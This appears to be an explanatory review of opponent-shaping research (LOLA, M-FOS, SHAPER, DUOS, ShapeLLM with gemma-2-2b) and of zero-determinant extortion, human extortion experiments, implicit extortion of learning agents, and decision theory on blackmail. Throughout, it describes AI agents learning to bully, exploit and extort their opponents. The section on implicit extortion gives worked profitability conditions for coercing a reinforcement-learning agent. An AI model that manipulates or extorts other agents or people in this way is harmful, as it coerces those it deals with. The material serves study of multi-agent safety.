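An agent with η = 3 gets 33.0 against one with η = 1, which gets 9.8. But an agent with η = 10 gets nothing against the same opponent, which gets almost the full 40. Hutter attributes this to LOLA projecting the opponent's current direction of learning forward in a straight line. The projection is reasonable for a few steps but poor for ten, because the opponent's direction changes as both agents learn.

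SOS learners can outmanoeuvre each other in a similar way. When Hutter paired one with η = 3 against one with η = 1, the first learned to ignore its predictions of what the other would do and went straight nearly every time, leaving the other to swerve. He compares this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window, though nobody had programmed the agent to commit itself.

Deployers choosing η face a harder problem in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents with η = 3 cooperate almost all the time and get 29.8 out of 30. In Chicken, η = 3 is the best choice, or close to it, against every value of the other agent's η in the table. But if both deployers choose it, each gets 21.2, only slightly more than two naive learners get.

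Some versions did much worse. The original versions of LOLA and SOS use a simplified formula that is accurate only for small steps. When Hutter used this formula with a large η, both drivers ended up going straight. To see how this can happen, suppose both drivers in the driving example already go straight every time. B's slope is 10 − 40 = −30, so A calculates that B's next probability of going straight is 1 − 30η. If η is above 0.025, this probability is less than 1/4, and A does best by continuing to go straight. B's calculation about A gives the same result, so neither swerves.

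SOS did not prevent these crashes, although it was designed to prevent this kind of arrogance. Its safeguard compares each step with the direction that anticipates the opponent's move, and here that anticipation is wrong. A naive learner in the same position would start to swerve because crashing loses it 30 points.

### Learning to shape by trial and error

LOLA needs to know the opponent's current policy, payoffs and learning rule, and it looks only a short way ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed the need for a formula describing how the opponent learns. Their method, M-FOS, treats the whole learning process as a larger game, in which a single move is the choice of a policy for an entire episode of the original game. Training in Chicken works as follows:

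1. Both players start with random policies.
2. They play an episode of repeated Chicken without changing these policies.
3. The opponent updates its policy using its own learning rule.
4. The shaper looks at both players' last policies and chooses its policy for the next episode.
5. After 100 episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the way the shaper makes these choices, so as to raise its total payoff over all 100.

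The method is model-free in that the shaper learns by trial and error how its policies affect the opponent's behaviour. Because the total covers all 100 episodes, the shaper can learn to accept a loss in an early episode if it changes the opponent's behaviour in later ones. In small games, however, the shaper sees the opponent's policy after each episode, which a real adversary often could not do.

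Lu and colleagues used a much more dangerous version of Chicken. If both players swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −100. With these payoffs, a player does better to swerve if there is more than a 1% chance that the other will go straight. The table shows the average payoff per round to the learner on the left.

| | Against M-FOS | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
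|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | −0.01 | 0.97 | −0.94 |
| Naive learner | −1.03 | 0.00 | −0.97 |
| LOLA | 0.87 | 0.94 | −85.96 |

M-FOS got 0.97 against a naive learner, which got −1.03. The payoffs add up to zero except in a crash, so the total of −0.06 means that the two crashed in only about 3 rounds in 10,000. The naive learner gave way almost immediately. LOLA did nearly as well against the naive learner without training over 100 episodes, which suggests that a shaper needs little skill to exploit a naive opponent in Chicken.

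LOLA's payoff of −85.96 against itself means that two LOLA learners crashed in about 86% of rounds. Lu and colleagues found that after a single update from most random starting policies, LOLA goes straight with high probability. It appears to keep going straight whatever the other player does.

This stubbornness also helps LOLA against M-FOS, the more sophisticated method. M-FOS normally starts with a random policy, and by the time it can choose a new one, LOLA is already going straight. M-FOS's best response is then to swerve, which leaves it with −0.94. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its policy for the first episode as well, the result reversed, with M-FOS getting 0.5 and LOLA getting −1.5.

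M-FOS avoided crashing into copies of itself only after Lu and colleagues had trained it against naive learners and then gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. The average of −0.01 shows that these agents hardly ever crashed, but not whether both swerved or one gave way, because the average is close to zero in both cases.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In Chicken, a shaper can win by going straight every time. In the prisoner's dilemma, constant defection gained Bully very little. To profit in that game, a shaper has to keep the other player cooperating while often defecting itself.

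Lu and colleagues tested this in a game where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner averaged −2.14. M-FOS did better than it would have under mutual cooperation, and the learner did worse than if it had always defected, which guarantees at least −2.

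M-FOS first played tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation, until the learner was cooperating reliably. It then switched between defection and a policy close to extortion, in which the other player still gains by cooperating but the extortioner takes most of the benefit. A naive learner changes its policy only a little after each episode, so it kept cooperating for a while after cooperation had stopped benefiting it. By the time it began to defect, M-FOS was rewarding cooperation again.

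This trick depends on the learner being slow, so Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an opponent that could see the shaper's next policy and work out its best response before playing. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, better than mutual cooperation, but this time it settled on a nearly pure extortion policy. An opponent that best-responds in this way adjusts to a sudden switch immediately, but it can still give in to extortion because cooperating is its best response.

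M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but this result depended on the training algorithm. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two algorithms and reported the better score in their main table. With the other algorithm, M-FOS and LOLA nearly tied, at −1.03 and −1.02.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tested whether a shaper has to keep changing its policy. They trained a small network, DUOS, as a learning rule. After each match, it uses the record of play to adjust the player's probabilities, without access to the opponent's policy or payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner ended up cooperating in 93% of rounds while the DUOS player cooperated in 16%. When the contest was replayed with the DUOS player using its final policy from the start, the same naive learner ended up cooperating in only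 14% of rounds. The final policy alone could not have produced the naive learner's cooperation, so the shaper had to build it up before exploiting it.

### Larger games

Matrix games such as Chicken offer only two moves, so it is obvious who is being aggressive. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified M-FOS for games where agents move around a grid and cooperating takes a series of actions. M-FOS uses one policy to play the game and another to shape the opponent, whereas their version, SHAPER, uses a single network with a memory that carries over between episodes. The network can therefore respond both to events in the current episode and to how the opponent has changed since earlier ones.

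In the Coin Game, players collect coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. SHAPER averaged 4.63 points per episode against a naive learner, which averaged −3.35. A simpler shaper with no memory across episodes did better, averaging 5.44 to the naive learner's −4.17. Khan and colleagues conclude that the Coin Game is a poor test of shaping because simple strategies are enough to win it.

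Shaping helped both sides in a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. SHAPER averaged 22.4 and its naive opponent 21.5, whereas pairs of naive learners averaged about 5.6 to 7 each. In both games the shaper was maximising only its own payoff. It exploited its opponent or led it to cooperate, depending on which gave it the higher payoff in each game.

### A language model as the shaper

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether language models can shape each other too. The experiments use gemma-2-2b, a small open model. The method, ShapeLLM, puts the shaper's memory into its prompt. Both models read a description of the game and the result of the last round, and the shaper also reads a running count of each combination of moves. Each model replies with a single letter, such as S for swerve or G for go straight.

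The models played episodes of 20 rounds. Training updated the naive model after every episode, but updated the shaper only after each series of five episodes. The shaper could therefore learn from how its opponent's behaviour changed across several updates. In this version of Chicken, each model gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3.

After training, the shaper averaged 2.98 a round and its opponent 1.01, almost exactly what they would get if the shaper always went straight and the opponent always swerved. Two naive models averaged 2.00 each. In each of the ten runs, one learned to go straight and the other to swerve, for payoffs of 3 and 1, but which model went straight varied between runs. Their averages therefore matched the payoff for both swerving, even though no pair learned to do that.

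Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced how often it swerved, and its opponent then adapted. Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with opponents that initially swerved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The shaper averaged 3.00, 2.99 and 2.95 against them, and even the opponent that started out aggressive learned to give way.

They also checked whether the shaper won only because it had more information. They trained two naive models together and gave one of them a count of the moves so far in the episode. That model won in 80% of runs and averaged 2.60 to the other's 1.38. Then they changed the letters that the other model used for its moves, from S and G to N and M. The better-informed model now lost every time, scoring 1.00 to the other's 3.00. The letters mattered because the model was more likely to produce some letters than others before training, and this initial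 bias decided who would swerve. The shaper, however, also beat the opponent that used N and M.

Slow learning is another possible explanation for the shaper's success. In the main Chicken experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues set the shaper's learning rate to a tenth of the naive model's to make training more stable. But learning slowly is an advantage in Chicken, even for a naive learner. Their check gave both models the same learning rate, so it can't show how much of the shaper's success came from this advantage. The early fall in the shaper's swerving suggests that it did more than learn slowly. An experiment pairing two naive models with different learning rates would settle the question.

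The prisoner's dilemma results are harder to explain this way, because stubbornness alone doesn't help a player there. The shaper averaged 3.96 out of a possible 4 and its opponent averaged 0.10, though the opponent could have had at least 1 by defecting. In a stag hunt, where both players do best by choosing the same risky option, the shaper raised both players' payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96.

Each model could send only a single letter, so neither could announce a threat or make a promise. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) lets models talk to each other during training, but it aims to produce agents that benefit each other and resist exploitation. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) comes closer to how spoken threats work, because its method acts on the opponent's beliefs rather than its policy parameters. The method improved behaviour in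 simple controlled games, but in more complex games with hidden roles, the results depended heavily on technical details of the training, such as the size of the learning signal.

### When two shapers meet

Most of these experiments pair a shaper with an opponent that does not account for being shaped. Lee and colleagues ran a tournament in which shapers also played one another. In their version of Chicken, both players get 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds and could learn between matches. The last column of the table shows each method's average against its six opponents, including two not shown in the table.

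| | Against M-FOS | Against SHAPER | Against LOLA | Against a naive learner | Against DUOS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | – | 0.06 | 0.38 | 3.91 | 0.30 | 1.34 |
| SHAPER | 0.26 | – | 0.23 | 3.92 | 0.27 | 1.35 |
| LOLA | 0.11 | 0.06 | – | 3.18 | 2.54 | 1.49 |
| Naive learner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.34 | – | 1.74 | 1.53 |
| DUOS | 0.11 | 0.07 | 2.44 | 3.51 | – | 1.52 |

M-FOS and SHAPER each got about 3.9 against the naive learner, close to the maximum of 4. Against each other they crashed in nearly every round and got 0.06 and 0.26. The naive learner swerved for both and got 0.98 each time, so its average was higher than theirs. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER crashed because they had trained only against naive learners, which never gives a shaper a reason to swerve.

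The averages are close together and depend on which agents take part. Without SHAPER in the tournament, LOLA averaged 1.78 and the naive learner 1.64. In a tournament of mostly naive learners, M-FOS and SHAPER would have come out well ahead.

DUOS had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma before playing Chicken, and it did not give way to M-FOS, which lowered both agents' payoffs. In the tournament without SHAPER, Lee and colleagues replaced it with a version of DUOS trained on Chicken itself, which had learned to swerve when M-FOS went straight. Its payoff against M-FOS rose from 0.11 to 0.98, and its average over the whole tournament rose from 1.81 to 2.11.

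M-FOS gained much more from the change. Its average rose from 1.60, which had tied it for last, to 2.31. The DUOS player's score also improved, but it fell from first place to third. For an agent that cares only about its own payoff, the ranking is irrelevant and learning to swerve was an improvement. But the change also made M-FOS a more successful choice than the agent that gave way to it.

### Choosing which agent to deploy

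The people who deploy these agents therefore face a strategic choice of their own. The results of Lu and colleagues show what kind of choice it is. Suppose each of two deployers must pick either a naive learner or LOLA to play Chicken on its behalf. The first deployer's average payoff per round is:

| | The other deploys a naive learner | The other deploys LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a naive learner | 0.00 | −0.97 |
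| Deploy LOLA | 0.94 | −85.96 |

This is a game of Chicken, with almost the same payoffs as the agents' own game. Each deployer does best by sending LOLA against a naive learner, and both do worst if both send LOLA. Sending LOLA is the better choice only if the chance that the other deployer will do the same is below about 1.1%. The deployers still face the problem of who should give way, but now they face it when they choose their agents. A deployer who can show that it has already sent LOLA gains the same advantage as a driver without a steering wheel.

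A company that uses a ready-made language model also makes this choice, perhaps without realising it. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open models play single rounds of Chicken against one another, 300 times for each pairing. Granite4.1 8B went straight in 96% of its games, while the models from the same family with 3 and 30 billion parameters never did.

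On a scale from 0 to 100, the two cautious models averaged 87.5 and 87.3, and the aggressive one averaged 69.6. Only crashes can explain the aggressive model's lower score. The models did not learn between rounds, and none tried to influence what another would learn. The differences came entirely from the tendencies each model already had when its deployer picked it.

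## How does extortion work as a rule of reward and punishment?

M-FOS and the agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) each found a rule for extortion in the prisoner's dilemma by trial and error. Press and Dyson had already derived a family of such rules with algebra in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). They called these rules zero-determinant strategies because the proof sets a certain determinant (a number calculated from a square table of numbers) to zero.

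A player using one of these strategies looks only at the last round. It needs four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have gone. If it chooses them suitably, the two players' long-run average scores must satisfy a fixed linear relation, whatever the other player does. For extortion, the relation is

own score − P = χ × (other's score − P)

Here P is the payoff when both defect, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor. A player's surplus is its score minus P. If χ is 1, both players get the same score, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that ensures this. If χ is 3, the extortioner's surplus is always three times the target's.

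Take the usual payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector against 0 for a lone cooperator. This rule enforces χ = 3:

| Last round | Extortioner's payoff | Target's payoff | Imbalance | Extortioner cooperates next with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
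| Only the target cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The imbalance is the extortioner's surplus in that round minus three times the target's. It is negative when the target has received more than the rule allows.

If the extortioner has just cooperated, it cooperates again with probability 1 + imbalance/26. If it has just defected, it cooperates with probability imbalance/26. After mutual cooperation the imbalance is −4, so it cooperates again with probability 1 − 4/26 = 11/13.

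Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof that this is enough. In each round, the extortioner's chance of cooperating changes on average by 1/26 of the imbalance. A probability can't end up more than 1 above or below where it started, however long the game lasts, so the expected imbalances can't add up to more than 26 points in either direction. Over 1,000 rounds, the average expected imbalance is therefore within 0.026 points of zero. The proof makes no assumption about how the target plays, so the target can't escape by using a longer memory or changing strategy often.

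A player can use the same method to fix the other's score. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, in the order of the table, the target averages exactly 2 whatever it does. A target whose score is fixed gains nothing by cooperating, so this version does not work for extortion. William Press discovered score-fixing strategies by accident. In the online discussion *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), he recalls that his search program kept crashing because he had assumed that each player's strategy affects that player's own score.

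### Why the target does best to cooperate

If the target always cooperates, the extortioner ends up cooperating in 7 of every 11 rounds. The target then averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and the extortioner 41/11, or about 3.73. If the target cooperates at random half the time, it averages 1.52 and the extortioner 2.56. If the target never cooperates, the extortioner soon stops cooperating too, and both average 1. The target can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much, and it does best by cooperating every time.

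Press and Dyson tested whether a learner would reach this best response. They gave the extortioner a factor of 5 and let the target improve its four probabilities in small steps, as a naive learner does. They tried ten settings for how easily the target could change each probability. In every case the target ended up with the most it could get, 1.59, while the extortioner got 3.94. They had no proof that this always happens, but they found no exceptions in many more trials.

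Some learners are harder to extort. In any single round the target earns more by defecting, and the reward for cooperating comes only later, through the extortioner's next moves. Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, points out that simple reinforcement learners, which credit each action with the payoff that immediately follows, will generally miss this later reward. Godfather had the same difficulty in teaching a learner without memory to cooperate. Even a target that looks ahead must be patient. Against the rule in the table, always cooperating is best only if the target values a point in the next round at no less than about 0.89 of a point now.

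Extortioners also gain little from demanding more. Raising the factor from 3 to 10 increases the most they can get from 3.73 to 4.13 points a round, and no factor takes it above 4.33. But the amount the target gains by always cooperating instead of always defecting falls from 0.91 points a round to 0.31, so a greedier extortioner needs a more patient target.

The rule is also not the extortioner's best response. Once the target always cooperates, the extortioner could get 5 a round by always defecting, at least until the target adapted. Extortion therefore depends on commitment, as Bully does, because the extortioner must stick to a rule that it has a short-term reason to abandon. Press and Dyson suggest that an extortioner facing a target that merely adapts should leave the strategy running.

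A target that expects the extortioner to respond can also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner will reduce its factor. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game. Game theorists have since designed "unbending" strategies, against which an adaptive extortioner earns more by demanding less. But if the extortioner's strategy is fixed, refusing only lowers the target's score.

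### Turning extortion round in Chicken

A target that refuses to cooperate brings both players down to the same score in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken it can leave the extortioner with a lower score than its own. Roemheld showed the result for Chicken by extending the method to that game and other two-player games. *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) later extended it to games with more than two actions.

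The difference comes from the baseline, which is the most a player can guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is P, the payoff when neither player gives way. In the first Chicken table, a crash gives each player −30, but a player can secure 0 by always swerving. An extortioner would naturally measure surplus from 0, since the target can get that much without its help. With χ = 3, the extortioner's score is then three times the target's.

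Roemheld's formula gives a range of rules that enforce this relation. In one of them, the extortioner swerves with probability 3/4 after both have swerved, 1/2 after only it has swerved, 1/6 after only the target has swerved, and 1/4 after a crash. These are the resulting averages:

| Target's behaviour | Extortioner's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | 36 | 12 |
| Swerves half the time, at random | 8.6 | 2.9 |
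| Always goes straight | −20 | −6.7 |

The target again does best by giving way. Swerving is the better move once the opponent goes straight in more than 25% of rounds, and the extortioner does so in at least 60% against any of these targets, so even a learner with no memory will give way. Extortion therefore works on simpler learners in Chicken than it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

But the factor of three applies to losses too. A target that always goes straight loses 6.7 points a round, while the extortioner loses 20. In Roemheld's own example, the extortion factor is 10. Each player gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 2 and the other gets 7. Over 10,000 simulated games, a target that never swerved averaged 1.85 and the extortioner 0.53. If the target had always swerved, it would have averaged about 2.49 and the extortioner about 6.88. By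 refusing to swerve, the target loses about 0.6 points a round and the extortioner loses about ten times as much.

An extortioner can prevent this reversal by measuring surplus from the crash payoff instead, since nobody can get less than that. Roemheld found that this limits the extortion factor, to 7/3 in the first Chicken table. At that limit, the extortioner goes straight every time once play has settled down, so it becomes Bully. It gets 40 instead of 36 from a target that gives way, but −30 instead of −20 from one that never does. An extortioner that cares only about its own payoff should therefore consider how likely the target is to refuse, and has no reason to prefer Bully just to avoid finishing behind the target.

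The reversal helps the target only if the extortioner adapts. Against a fixed rule, a target that goes straight earns 18.7 points a round less than one that swerves, so a naive learner will move back towards swerving. An extortioner that is also learning has a strong reason to change its rule when the target refuses to swerve.

### Extortion in evolving populations

Press and Dyson called their adapting target an "evolutionary" player. In the same online discussion, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected that individuals adapt but only populations evolve. In a population, others copy a successful strategy, so its users increasingly play each other. If two extortioners each demand a larger surplus than the other, both demands can be met only if neither gets any surplus. Much the same problem arose when M-FOS and SHAPER crashed into each other.

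Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated a population whose members usually copied more successful players and occasionally tried a new strategy at random. Extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation get started. An extortioner does as well as a constant defector when the two play each other, so extortioners can grow in number by chance among defectors. Once defectors are rare, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift can take over. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

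The simulations favoured extortion only in populations of about ten players or fewer. In populations that small, each opponent is a large part of the competition, so beating one's opponent matters more than earning a high score. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) reports that generous strategies, which forgive defection, do best in all but the smallest populations. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013), extortioners again matter only temporarily, by moving a population from selfish strategies towards ones that never earn more than their opponents.

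Extortion did much better when the two players came from separate populations, such as host animals and the microbes inside them, because extortioners then never met each other. Hilbe and colleagues found that if both populations evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. If the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually developed extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. A fast learner loses to a slow one in Chicken for a similar reason. A company that rarely changes its product could be in the hosts' position when it deals with agents that learn from every interaction.

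### People do not always give in

The theory assumes that the target cares only about its own score. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this with 60 biology students, who each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The researchers didn't tell them how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. Half the students faced an extortionate program. The other half faced a generous one, which bore the larger share of any shortfall from the mutual cooperation payoff. The strong extortion program had a factor of 3, as in the example above, but reacted more sharply to each round.

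Every program gave the students a financial reason to cooperate in every round. Students cooperated in 67.7% of rounds against the generous programs, rising to 76% in the last ten. They cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs, and a third of those students never cooperated in the last ten. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs did.

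A student who cooperated with the strong extortion program 10% less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal to cooperate as punishment for unfairness. It seems less likely that the students had too little time to learn that cooperation paid, because they did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives.

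Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) got the opposite result in *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*. They used the same strong extortion and strong generosity programs with 64 students, but extended the game to 500 rounds and told the students they were playing a computer. The table gives the programs' earnings in points per round, with the first experiment's payments converted at ten cents a point. The first experiment's cooperation rates also include its milder programs.

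| | Hilbe and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with extortionate programs | 34.2% | 68.4% |
| Cooperation with generous programs | 67.7% | 64.5% |
| Earnings of the strong extortion program | 1.92 | 2.94 |
| Earnings of the strong generosity program | 2.37 | 2.26 |

The students learned to give in, as the theory predicts. In the longer experiment, their cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Half of the extortion programs earned more than the 3 points they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

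Xu and colleagues changed both the length of the game and what the students knew, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. But more time to learn is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their students already cooperated with the extortioner far more in the first 100 rounds than the earlier students did over all 60. Xu's students may have seen less point in punishing a program than in punishing a person, although the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

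People try extortion when the circumstances favour it. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a game in which one player can profit by cooperating only part of the time, as long as the other keeps cooperating. When the potential victims saw only their partner's previous move, none of the 27 would-be extortioners averaged more than the mutual cooperation payoff. When the victims could see how often their partner had cooperated in all earlier rounds, 10 of 29 did, and 17 did when they programmed their strategies in advance. A visible record lets an extortioner build a reputation for cooperating just often enough to keep the victim cooperating, and the extortioner loses that reputation by cooperating less.

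Power over the other player also helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some participants could replace their partners. The 13 who behaved as extortioners averaged 27.1 cents and their partners averaged 16.1 cents, while the 16 who did not averaged 22.1 cents. Without such an advantage, extortion may not pay. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned more than generous ones only because of a €10 bonus for beating their partners.

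### Extortion without a threat

None of these programs announced what it would do, so the students and the learners had to discover from experience that refusing led to worse results. When a manipulator trains a target this way, AI safety researchers call it implicit extortion. The manipulator does some harm whenever the target fails to act as it wants, and a target that learns from rewards gradually comes to comply.

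Suppose a manipulator asks an AI agent for $100 every day. Whenever the agent doesn't pay, the manipulator launches a cyberattack that costs the agent $150 and the manipulator $500. A person would recognise this as extortion, but a reinforcement learner just finds that paying costs $100 and not paying costs $150, so it learns to pay. If it still explores by refusing one request in ten, over ten requests the manipulator collects $900 and spends $500 on one attack, for a profit of $400.

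Whether such a scheme pays depends on two ratios. Payment efficiency is the manipulator's gain from a payment divided by the target's cost, here 100/100 = 1. Destructive efficiency is the harm to the target divided by the manipulator's cost of inflicting it, here 150/500 = 0.3. If ε is the share of requests the target refuses while exploring, a manipulator can profit when, roughly,

payment efficiency × destructive efficiency > ε

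To see why, suppose the manipulator inflicts just enough harm to make paying the better choice. For each dollar it demands, it gains an amount equal to the payment efficiency when the target pays, which happens in a share 1 − ε of cases. In the remaining share ε, it spends one dollar divided by the destructive efficiency on punishing the refusal. The exact right side of the condition is therefore ε/(1 − ε), which is almost the same as ε when exploration is rare. In the example, the left side is 0.3 and the exact right side is 0.11. If harm costs the manipulator less than it costs the target, both ratios may be 1 or more, and extortion is then profitable at any realistic rate of exploration.

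The calculation leaves out the cost of training the agent to pay. If the agent rarely paid at first, the manipulator would have to launch many expensive attacks. It is cheaper to start with rewards, such as returning $20 whenever the agent sends $10. Once the agent pays reliably, the manipulator can reduce the reward and start punishing refusals. M-FOS learned a similar strategy.

Exploration could in principle protect the agent. If each attack costs the manipulator $500, the manipulator loses money when the agent refuses more than one request in six. Refusing one in five would cost the agent an average of $110 per request instead of $100, which would be worthwhile if it made the manipulator give up. But the extra $10 pushes the agent's learning updates back towards paying. The benefit of deterring this manipulator, or others who might copy it, would come too late for the learning algorithm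 to connect it with any particular refusal.

If reinforcement learning can't produce the foresight to resist extortion, reinforcement learners shouldn't make good extortioners either, because extorting requires looking about as far ahead as resisting does. Even then, people could do the extorting, as could AI systems trained to imitate them. The shaping experiments also weaken this objection, because M-FOS was itself a reinforcement learner and needed only a longer time horizon than its naive opponents.

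Extortion differs from other unpleasant things an agent learns to avoid because a manipulator punishes refusal in the expectation that the target will respond. An agent may also learn to carry an umbrella to avoid getting wet, but rain falls whether or not people carry umbrellas. A learner that treats other agents as part of its environment can't make this distinction.

Even an agent with a rule against giving in to extortion would need to recognise it. Suppose a rival secretly organises a smear campaign whenever a company changes its product. The company sees only that complaints follow the changes, and may reasonably conclude that its customers dislike the changes. If it ignored every such pattern it couldn't explain, it would also ignore a lot of useful evidence.

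Extortion is hard to tell apart from ordinary trade, because a seller also withholds something until the buyer pays. A person who charges $5 for a hamburger and one who demands $60 not to padlock someone else's storage unit both make paying the better choice. One difference is that a reputation for paying benefits customers by attracting sellers, but it exposes extortion victims to more demands. A reinforcement learner that compares only the payoffs from paying and refusing can't tell which kind of reputation it is building.

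## How does complying with a threat differ from having a policy of giving in?

Compliance means doing what a threat demands on a given occasion, whatever produced the behaviour, so a Q-learner that swerves for Bully is complying. Acquiescence means a policy of conceding to threats, which is judged partly by its effect on who will make them. An agent that pays $100 a day to avoid a $150 cyberattack makes the cheaper choice each time a demand arrives, but it might do better with a policy of refusing, because the demands might then stop. Decision theorists ask whether conceding is the right policy when threateners choose targets by predicting how those targets will respond.

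An agent that learned to comply with every threat may look the same from the outside as one whose designer deliberately chose a policy of giving in, and it attracts as many threats. But the learner only ever compared complying with refusing after a threat had arrived. Judging a policy of giving in requires comparing everything that happens to an agent that gives in, including the threats it attracts, with everything that happens to one that refuses.

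Writers on threats use terms for giving in inconsistently. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* calls a strategy compliant if its user never earns more than the opponent, so compliance there is a property of a whole policy. Xu and colleagues write that most of their students "gradually accede to the extortion", which describes learned behaviour. Decision theorists mostly write about "paying", "submitting" or "conceding", and "acquiescence" is not an established term among them.

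### A blackmail case with numbers

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both herself and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Her predictions are always correct. The program notifies the victim by letter. Should a victim who receives the letter pay?

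Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best effects, taking as given everything the action can't affect. The program is already running, so the victim loses $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing, and CDT recommends paying.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that an agent would be happiest to learn it had taken, given what it already knows. A victim who has received the letter would much rather learn that they paid $1,000 than that they refused and publication followed, so EDT also recommends paying.

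Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a procedure. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that FDT recommends the output "that has the best effects across all instances of that algorithm". The blackmailer's prediction counts as one of these instances, because she predicts by working through the victim's reasoning. If the procedure's output on receiving a letter is to pay, she foresees this and starts the program, and the victim loses $1,000. If the output is to refuse, she foresees that and never starts the program. FDT therefore recommends refusing, even after the letter has arrived.

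An agent's decision can match an earlier prediction of it without affecting the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate prediction of it to two calculators working on the same sum. The calculators show the same answer although neither influences the other, and it would make little sense to imagine only one of them showing a different answer.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives the same recommendation through different reasoning. The agent evaluates whole policies from the position it was in before it learned anything, then follows the best one whatever happens. Before any letter arrives, a policy of paying looks likely to cost $1,000, while a policy of refusing looks likely to cost nothing. Levinstein and Soares (2020) call FDT a generalisation of Dai's theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that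 chooses policies rather than single actions, though they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, an agent that refuses never receives a letter, and it may seem pointless to ask what it should do with one. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the agents that would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, and a policy of paying still costs $1,000. FDT recommends refusing, even to the unlucky agent that has received a letter by mistake and will now lose $1,000,000. The policies cost the same at an error rate of 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which FDT would recommend paying. This must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.)

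More generally, refusing is the better policy if

(chance of a threat if one refuses) / (chance of a threat if one pays) < (cost of paying) / (cost of the threatened harm)

The right side is 1/1,000 in the blackmail case, so a policy of refusing has to prevent more than 99.9% of threats. In the cyberattack example it is 100/150, so refusing is the better policy if it prevents more than a third of the demands. If refusing prevents none, FDT recommends paying, as CDT does, so FDT is not a rule of never giving in. Against an opponent as unresponsive as Bully, all four theories recommend swerving, which gives threateners a reason to ignore their targets' policies and race to commit first.

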